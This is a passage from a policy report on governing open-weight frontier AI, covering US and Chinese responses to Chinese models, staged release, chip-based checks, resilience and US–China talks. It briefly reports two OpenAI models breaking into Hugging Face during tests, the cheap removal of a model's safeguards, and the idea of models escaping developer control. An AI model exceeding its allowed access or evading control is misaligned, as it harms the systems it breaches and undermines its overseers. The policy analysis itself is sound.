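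A ban on the weights themselves would be very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware notes that people keep copies on many public sites and share them by torrent, and that a company can run a model on machines with no internet connection. If someone fine-tunes a Chinese model, compresses it or distills it into another model, it may be unclear whether the result still counts as Chinese. A listed American company might still obey a ban because it has lawyers and a lot to lose, but a criminal would not.

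### What Washington had done by December 2026

Federal purchasing rules had gone furthest. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon could no longer sign contracts with Alibaba, Baidu and the other firms on its list of 188 Chinese military companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). That rule covers companies rather than models, and downloading Alibaba's Qwen models does not require a contract. The Department of Homeland Security's October order went further by covering DeepSeek's models as well as the company.

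The US government itself has had trouble avoiding Chinese models. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using one of Alibaba's models to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

In September, officials issued a different warning from the one they had considered in 2025. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...* (2026), a joint advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It is mainly meant to help American developers detect and prevent this extraction, rather than to tell American companies to stop using Chinese models.

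*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the distillation accusations had not led to any Entity List designations by mid-October. A month later, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

Reuters also reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The requirement would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. The aim was to embarrass companies out of using Chinese models without imposing a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it mostly used American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. It was unclear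 whether the plan had much support within the administration.

Congress emphasised competing with Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation, for which they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 non-binding recommendations. The committees want the government to build up an American open-weight programme, bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an "AI bill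 of materials", a record of the models inside a product.

Industry lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Dependence and misuse are different problems

The House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers, mostly small rural ones, bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

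Limits on American use are a sensible response to that problem. A hospital or power company that never adopts a Chinese model cannot come to depend on one or be affected by any hidden behaviour in its weights. The bill of materials seems the most useful recommendation, since a purchasing ban can work only if agencies know what they are buying. The record for Cursor's Composer 2 would have to show Moonshot's work as well as Cursor's.

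Misuse is a separate problem. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. None of the American options would have prevented this, and they would not stop the same attacker from breaking into an American bank, because the attacker does not need permission to use the model.

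A broad ban could make this problem worse, because defenders who obey the law would lose access to Chinese models while attackers would keep it. Uren makes a similar point, citing Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. American open models may become good substitutes, but in early December the best of them was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

The US government could restrict American weights more effectively, since Amazon and Meta would obey an order. But export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which Just Security argued would destroy open access. The controls would also do little to prevent misuse within the United States. Withholding Ergo or Muse Spark Open would barely hinder attackers while stronger Chinese models remain free to download.

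Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would treat American and Chinese models with the same abilities alike, which makes more sense than a rule based on nationality if the concern is safety. Like the other options, it would apply only in the United States. Moonshot might adjust a model so that it could sell it there, but if it did not, the weights would still be available everywhere else.

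### Why Beijing has allowed the releases

Only China's government can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. The day after K3 was announced, Dean Ball, who had served in the White House and by July 2026 headed strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to have open weights. A week later, Uren predicted that the "golden age" of strong open models was ending, because a government so concerned with control would not be comfortable with them for long.

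Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that this is much of a puzzle. Observers have predicted a crackdown since R1, but the releases have continued. He suggests the prediction may rest on a mistaken idea of what Chinese officials fear. Foreigners often assume officials will act when dissidents can use open models against the Communist Party. But people in China have to identify themselves to get online, the authorities watch the platforms closely, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A dissident with a copy of K3 would still have trouble reaching a large audience.

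Open weights benefit China in fairly concrete ways. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5 percent of America's computing power, so it helps that foreign hosts run Chinese models on their own chips. Chinese chipmakers benefit too.

Open models also serve China's foreign policy. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with models instead of loans. Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

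Cheung and Wang add a security reason. If Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces have the weights, they can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed that the risk of being cut off was real. But this reason only explains why the Chinese state wants its own copies, not why the weights are published, since a developer could give them to a ministry privately.

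An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights has little effect on China's security, because most people lack the computing power to threaten the country and the United States already has stronger models. This argument doesn't account for attackers with modest budgets. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each, and Chinese organisations also use flawed software.

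Webster's own explanation is that Beijing can wait. Chinese models follow American ones by some months, so officials expect the Americans to run into any extraordinary dangers first, leaving time to block a Chinese release. This works better for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, than for misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so officials could not learn from its release what happens when criminals everywhere have a model with similar skills. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was a better test of that.

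### Tiers, meetings and a draft rule

In his July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for open source and then for efforts to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Chinese scholars have suggested ways to do it. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a round table on open source, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

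| Tier | What it covers | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic and general-purpose technology | File with a regulator, then publish |
| 2 | Strategic and frontier technology | Pass a security review and comply with export controls |
| 3 | Core technology bearing on national security | Keep it closed, or open it only within strict limits |

Chen did not say where K3 would fall, but "frontier" suggests at least the second tier. Huang Li, whose research is state-funded, would go further and ban the publication of any model that people could use to make biological or chemical weapons or to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would cover GLM-5.3 and probably every other strong coding model, since a model that can repair flaws can also find them.

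None of this is law, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiers to a general audience, which suggests some official interest. Cheung and Wang also cite a Reuters report from 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. At the meetings, officials raised the possibility of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The meetings did not immediately stop open-weight releases, since Moonshot announced K3 nine days after the report and published the weights on 27 July.

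The Commerce Ministry's October 2026 draft rule on sharing frontier models abroad is the closest thing to a legal version of Chen's second tier. Approval would be automatic for open-source technology, so the draft is for now stricter on closed models sold to foreigners than on models given away, much as the American framework of 2025 was. Unlike Washington, Beijing would have a working approval system and could remove the exemption whenever it wanted. In November the House committees still described limits on foreign access only as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

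Officials also have milder options than a ban. Webster mentions removing dangerous material from training data and training models to refuse harmful requests. A regulator could require either as a condition of release, although users can undo the refusal training. It could also require a longer delay before publication, as Z.ai chose voluntarily with GLM-5.3.

Chinese companies might also close their models without a government order. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing the attention that R1 brought DeepSeek. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company. If those customers began to trust Chinese services, Chinese companies would have less reason to release their weights. Webster thinks Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed for similar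 business reasons.

### If China closed its best models

Of the assumptions behind "frontier AI", the one that developers keep control after release would be restored the most if Moonshot withheld K4's weights. Moonshot could monitor K4's use, ban users and withdraw the model if something went wrong, and Beijing could order it to do so. But K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation, and people could keep improving them.

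Progress in open models would then depend on Western companies. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out about 175 days after a closed model first reached its level. A closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026, so with the same lag, an American open model would match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Open models would then start improving again, about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. That estimate rests on a single release, and it may be optimistic because Nvidia and Thinking Machines have both used Chinese open models to produce training data and would have to find another source.

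An extra three months would let defenders with a new closed model that can find flaws repair more of them before attackers had the same ability. That would not be enough time to make a dangerous ability rare.

Closing models would not change how many companies can build near-frontier ones, because the teams that made them would still exist. But fewer people would have copies of the newest models, and some companies that now build on Chinese weights would have to buy access from a closed developer. Training compute would also remain just as poor a way to identify Chinese developers, since a closed model trained like K3 would still use well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

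If Chinese models were no longer released as open weights, Western governments would have even less influence over their developers than they have now. When DeepSeek published V4-Pro, CAISI could download the weights and test them on chips of its choice without asking anyone. If Moonshot sold K4 only through its servers, American and British testers would depend on Moonshot for continued access. If Beijing confined the model to China, as in the strictest version of the tiers, they might not be able to test it at all.

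## What forms of governance do not depend on a few known developers?

Most rules and restrictions on frontier AI apply to developers, so they work poorly when a developer is abroad or has already published its model's weights. Five groups of proposals are meant to rely less on developers, but most still depend on at least one of the four assumptions from 2023.

| Proposal | What it no longer assumes | What it still assumes |
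|---|---|---|
| Release by degrees | Developers control their models after release | Developers are few enough to follow common rules |
| Regulating large companies | Training compute identifies the developers that matter | Those developers are few, and governments can reach them |
| Duties on hosts and checks in chips | Developers are few and keep control after release | Training compute identifies the models that matter |
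| Preparing society | Governments can reach every developer | A few closed developers reach new abilities first |
| US–China agreement | One government can reach every developer | Developers are few, and each answers to its own government |

### Release by degrees

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposed in 2025 that developers release a model only as openly as they can show to be safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a riskier one, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would keep the model closed.

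Meta vetted who could download its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked within about a week. Özcan and colleagues would hold recipients to security standards as well as vetting them, which should make leaks rarer, but a single leak is enough to make a model public. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turned the general idea into a procedure. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It adapts the earlier Chinese framework with yellow and red lines, which relied on checking users, filtering requests and overseeing deployment. A developer that publishes weights can do none of these things, so the new version has different measures at each of six stages:

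1. Identify the risks. The developer considers misuse and accidents. The framework leaves out loss of human control, because its authors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely.
2. Set thresholds. The developer judges together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do and how well society could cope.
3. Analyse the model. Testers try to remove its safeguards and train it for harmful work, then compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere.
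4. Put it in a zone. The developer publishes a green model in full, restricts or staggers the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one.
5. Reduce the risks. The most durable measure is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Later safeguards are easier to remove.
6. Share responsibility. Companies that adapt, host or sell the model need their own checks, because the developer's do not reach them.

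Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because an open model's developer cannot filter requests or ban users. They add that a level of ability may be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a less prepared one. But people in every country can download published weights as soon as they are released, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared country.

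The framework cites Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as good practice because security partners tested the model before the weights came out. It recommends only light measures for models "well below the frontier" but does not define that threshold. A model several months behind the leaders can still be dangerous, as Epoch AI showed when it used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

Both proposals depend on developers' cooperation. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company may withhold a model for safety reasons while another freely publishes a similar one. They hope that government safety institutes will agree on common tests, but an institute in London cannot make a company in Beijing use them.

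Their standard of proof is also very hard to meet because, as David Krueger points out, tests cannot show that a model is safe. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers who had to demonstrate safety before publishing might never publish another strong model. The framework's green zone is more workable because it requires only that the remaining risk be broadly acceptable.

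### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI instead of setting compute thresholds for individual models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

A covered company might have to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous behaviour in any model it was training, storing or using, and to report big decisions made between regular reports. The law would not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, which is difficult to decide for products such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

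Regulating the company also covers dangers that do not come from releasing a model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by staff. For example, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A rule that took effect only on release would not have covered the stronger one, which was still a research prototype.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a company divided its spending among subsidiaries to escape regulation, the move would be obvious among so few firms, and that American law already has ways to treat linked companies as one.

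They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek, for example, was probably still far below the $1 billion line when it published R1, even with salaries added to its estimated $25 million to $58 million of research computing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose special risks and need their own rules. For models behind the frontier, they admit they do not have "any very good answer". They write that strict limits on who may possess or use such models could threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

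### Hosts, compute suppliers and chips

Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on rented chips or a hosting company, which could check who its customers are and watch for misuse. Tse and colleagues see the companies that distribute and deploy models as the main place left for such controls.

Governments could require these checks or make hosts pay for harm. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, discusses the second option in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company can be liable for a defective AI product even without negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it applies to companies that build open-weight models into products they sell.

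Hosts could do more, since none blocked Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. But a host that tried to block such attacks would often block defenders too, as closed providers did with Hugging Face.

An attacker can also move to a less careful host abroad or run a small model on a laptop. Gomes expects strict controls to push activity into places that are harder to see. As evidence that people get around chip controls, he cites a network that American authorities broke up in 2025. It had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

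He therefore proposes building checks into the chips themselves, starting with three rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of compute.
- A model trained with about as much compute as the current frontier models could run only as registered copies.
- Chips would regularly confirm that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a check would lose some functions but would not shut down.

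In principle, a chip could prove that a developer had stayed below a compute limit without revealing the developer's model or data. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would review the records and investigate missing reports or suspicious patterns.

This plan relies on there being few chipmakers rather than few developers. Gomes notes that Nvidia designs most frontier chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. But Meituan says it trained its LongCat model on Chinese chips, so China would have to build the same checks into its own chips.

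Chips without the checks would stay in use for years. Gomes compares this to leaded petrol, which countries also phased out gradually. A bigger worry is that a government could use the controls to shut down critics or business rivals. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, let outsiders audit the records, and make the rules expire unless governments renewed them. He concedes that verifying total training compute on a large scale is still a research problem.

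These starting rules don't address the danger he stresses most, that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. He cites an experiment that did so with ten training examples for less than $0.20. A record of large training runs would not include such a small one. The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with open weights, which are published so that anyone can copy them.

### Using the lag to prepare

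In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that governments cannot keep a given AI capability from criminals indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

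Toner would treat the lag between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time for society to prepare. It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. She supports both better forecasts, which would make the buffer start earlier, and a temporary delay in open releases, which would make it end later.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also impedes beneficial uses. They urged governments to reduce the harm from abilities that do spread.

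Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even more on preparation. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most. They argue that trying to delay the spread of these abilities any longer would mean licensing models and restricting both open weights and access to capable closed models.

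They would rather pay people to report software flaws, test the security of hospitals and schools, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter who built a model or whether an attacker used AI, so they do not depend on any of the four assumptions.

For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale people cannot match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that society can also cope with AI's hacking abilities, though they accept that the early internet went through a bad period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

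The comparison is encouraging, but a model that builds a working attack does more of the attacker's job than a tool that only finds a flaw. Zhang cites early polling that suggests experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The most serious difficulty is getting governments to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. They argue that the United States needs to get better at ordinary policymaking. This is good advice, but following it may take much longer than an open model takes to catch up.

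### What could defenders finish in four to seven months?

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that can find flaws in common software and turn them into working attacks. Based on the lag AISI measured for hacking in July 2026, an open model would have the same ability between early May and early August.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, and GLM-5.3, whose weights followed in late August.

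The table lists the main jobs for defenders, with rough estimates of how long they take.

| Job | Likely time | Done before the open model arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Search important software for flaws with the closed model | Weeks, for those with access | Mostly |
| Write and test fixes | Days for a well-staffed project, months for some volunteers | Partly |
| Install fixes on browsers and phones | Days or weeks, with automatic updates | Mostly |
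| Install fixes in hospitals, factories and water systems | Months to years | Mostly not |
| Find every old program that contains a flawed component | Years | No |
| Plan and rehearse recovery from a major attack | Months | Partly |

Early users of Mythos Preview showed that finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of securing software. Installing the fixes takes longer. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. Its maintainers quickly published fixes, but a US government review board concluded the next year that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

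So the lag is long enough to protect most browsers and phones from known flaws, but too short for much of the equipment that hospitals and power companies use. It is also short for biological threats. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

Defenders also have to keep patching after they fix the known flaws. A model like GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack within a day, so once such a model is in circulation, users may need to install every later fix within hours. The best use of the buffer may therefore be to switch more systems to automatic updates and isolate machines that nobody can update quickly.

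Developers could give defenders more time by warning them before release. If the warning came 114 days ahead, the estimated time between the end of Mythos's training and Fable 5's release, a buffer of four to seven months would grow to roughly eight to eleven. But the closed developer would have to recognise the danger early and tell people about it, so this approach still depends on a few known companies.

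Toner warns that the buffer could also be much shorter than expected. If someone found a way to make already published models far better at hacking, defenders might have almost no time. She does not expect preparation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China can control all the leading developers, but together they could influence most of them. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time.

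President Xi visited the United States later that month. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). The governments then announced a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

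*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the U.S. and Chinese announcements. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention open weights or limits on any model.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese bank, the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

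Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a promising subject for a fuller agreement because both countries face it. Participants in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, have explored whether the governments could cooperate on it (Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*). One modest option is for each government to test its own developers' strongest models and delay releasing the weights if the tests find a dangerous new ability. Defenders in both countries could use the delay to repair their systems.

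Such a deal would be hard to reach. Each side would worry that the other was using the delay to get ahead. Washington has also exempted open models from its review framework, so it would be asking Beijing for a restriction it does not impose at home. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, could publish without waiting.

An agreement could still be useful without covering everyone. A joint delay would affect the strongest open models, which are the most likely to bring a new danger. Either government could also easily see if the other's developers broke the deal by publishing early.

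### Which proposals fit together?

Several of these proposals could give defenders more time. Defenders would learn of new dangers earlier from large companies' reports, and staged release would delay the moment when anyone could download a model with the same ability. An agreement with China would extend that delay to the strongest open models. Defenders could use the time for resilience work, which would still help if the other measures failed.

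Checks built into chips and a US–China agreement may depend on each other. Neither government is likely to accept chips that the other could switch off, so they would have to control the system jointly. An agreement to limit training would also be hard to verify without checks of this kind. Toner is pessimistic about using such checks to stop terrorists, but thinks they might help enforce a US–China agreement on advanced AI.

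Holding hosts liable could weaken resilience, because a hosting company that feared lawsuits might drop the models that defenders need, or filter them so heavily that they refuse security work. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, but many hospitals could not. Requiring hosts to check their customers, while keeping access open for verified defenders, would probably do less harm than broad liability.

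The deepest disagreement is over withholding models. Özcan and colleagues write that if a model cannot be released safely, "it must not be released at all". Kapoor and Narayanan fear that enforcing this rule would give governments increasing control over what people may build and publish. Both sides might accept a short delay with a fixed end date while defenders repair particular systems. Toner already supports such delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.
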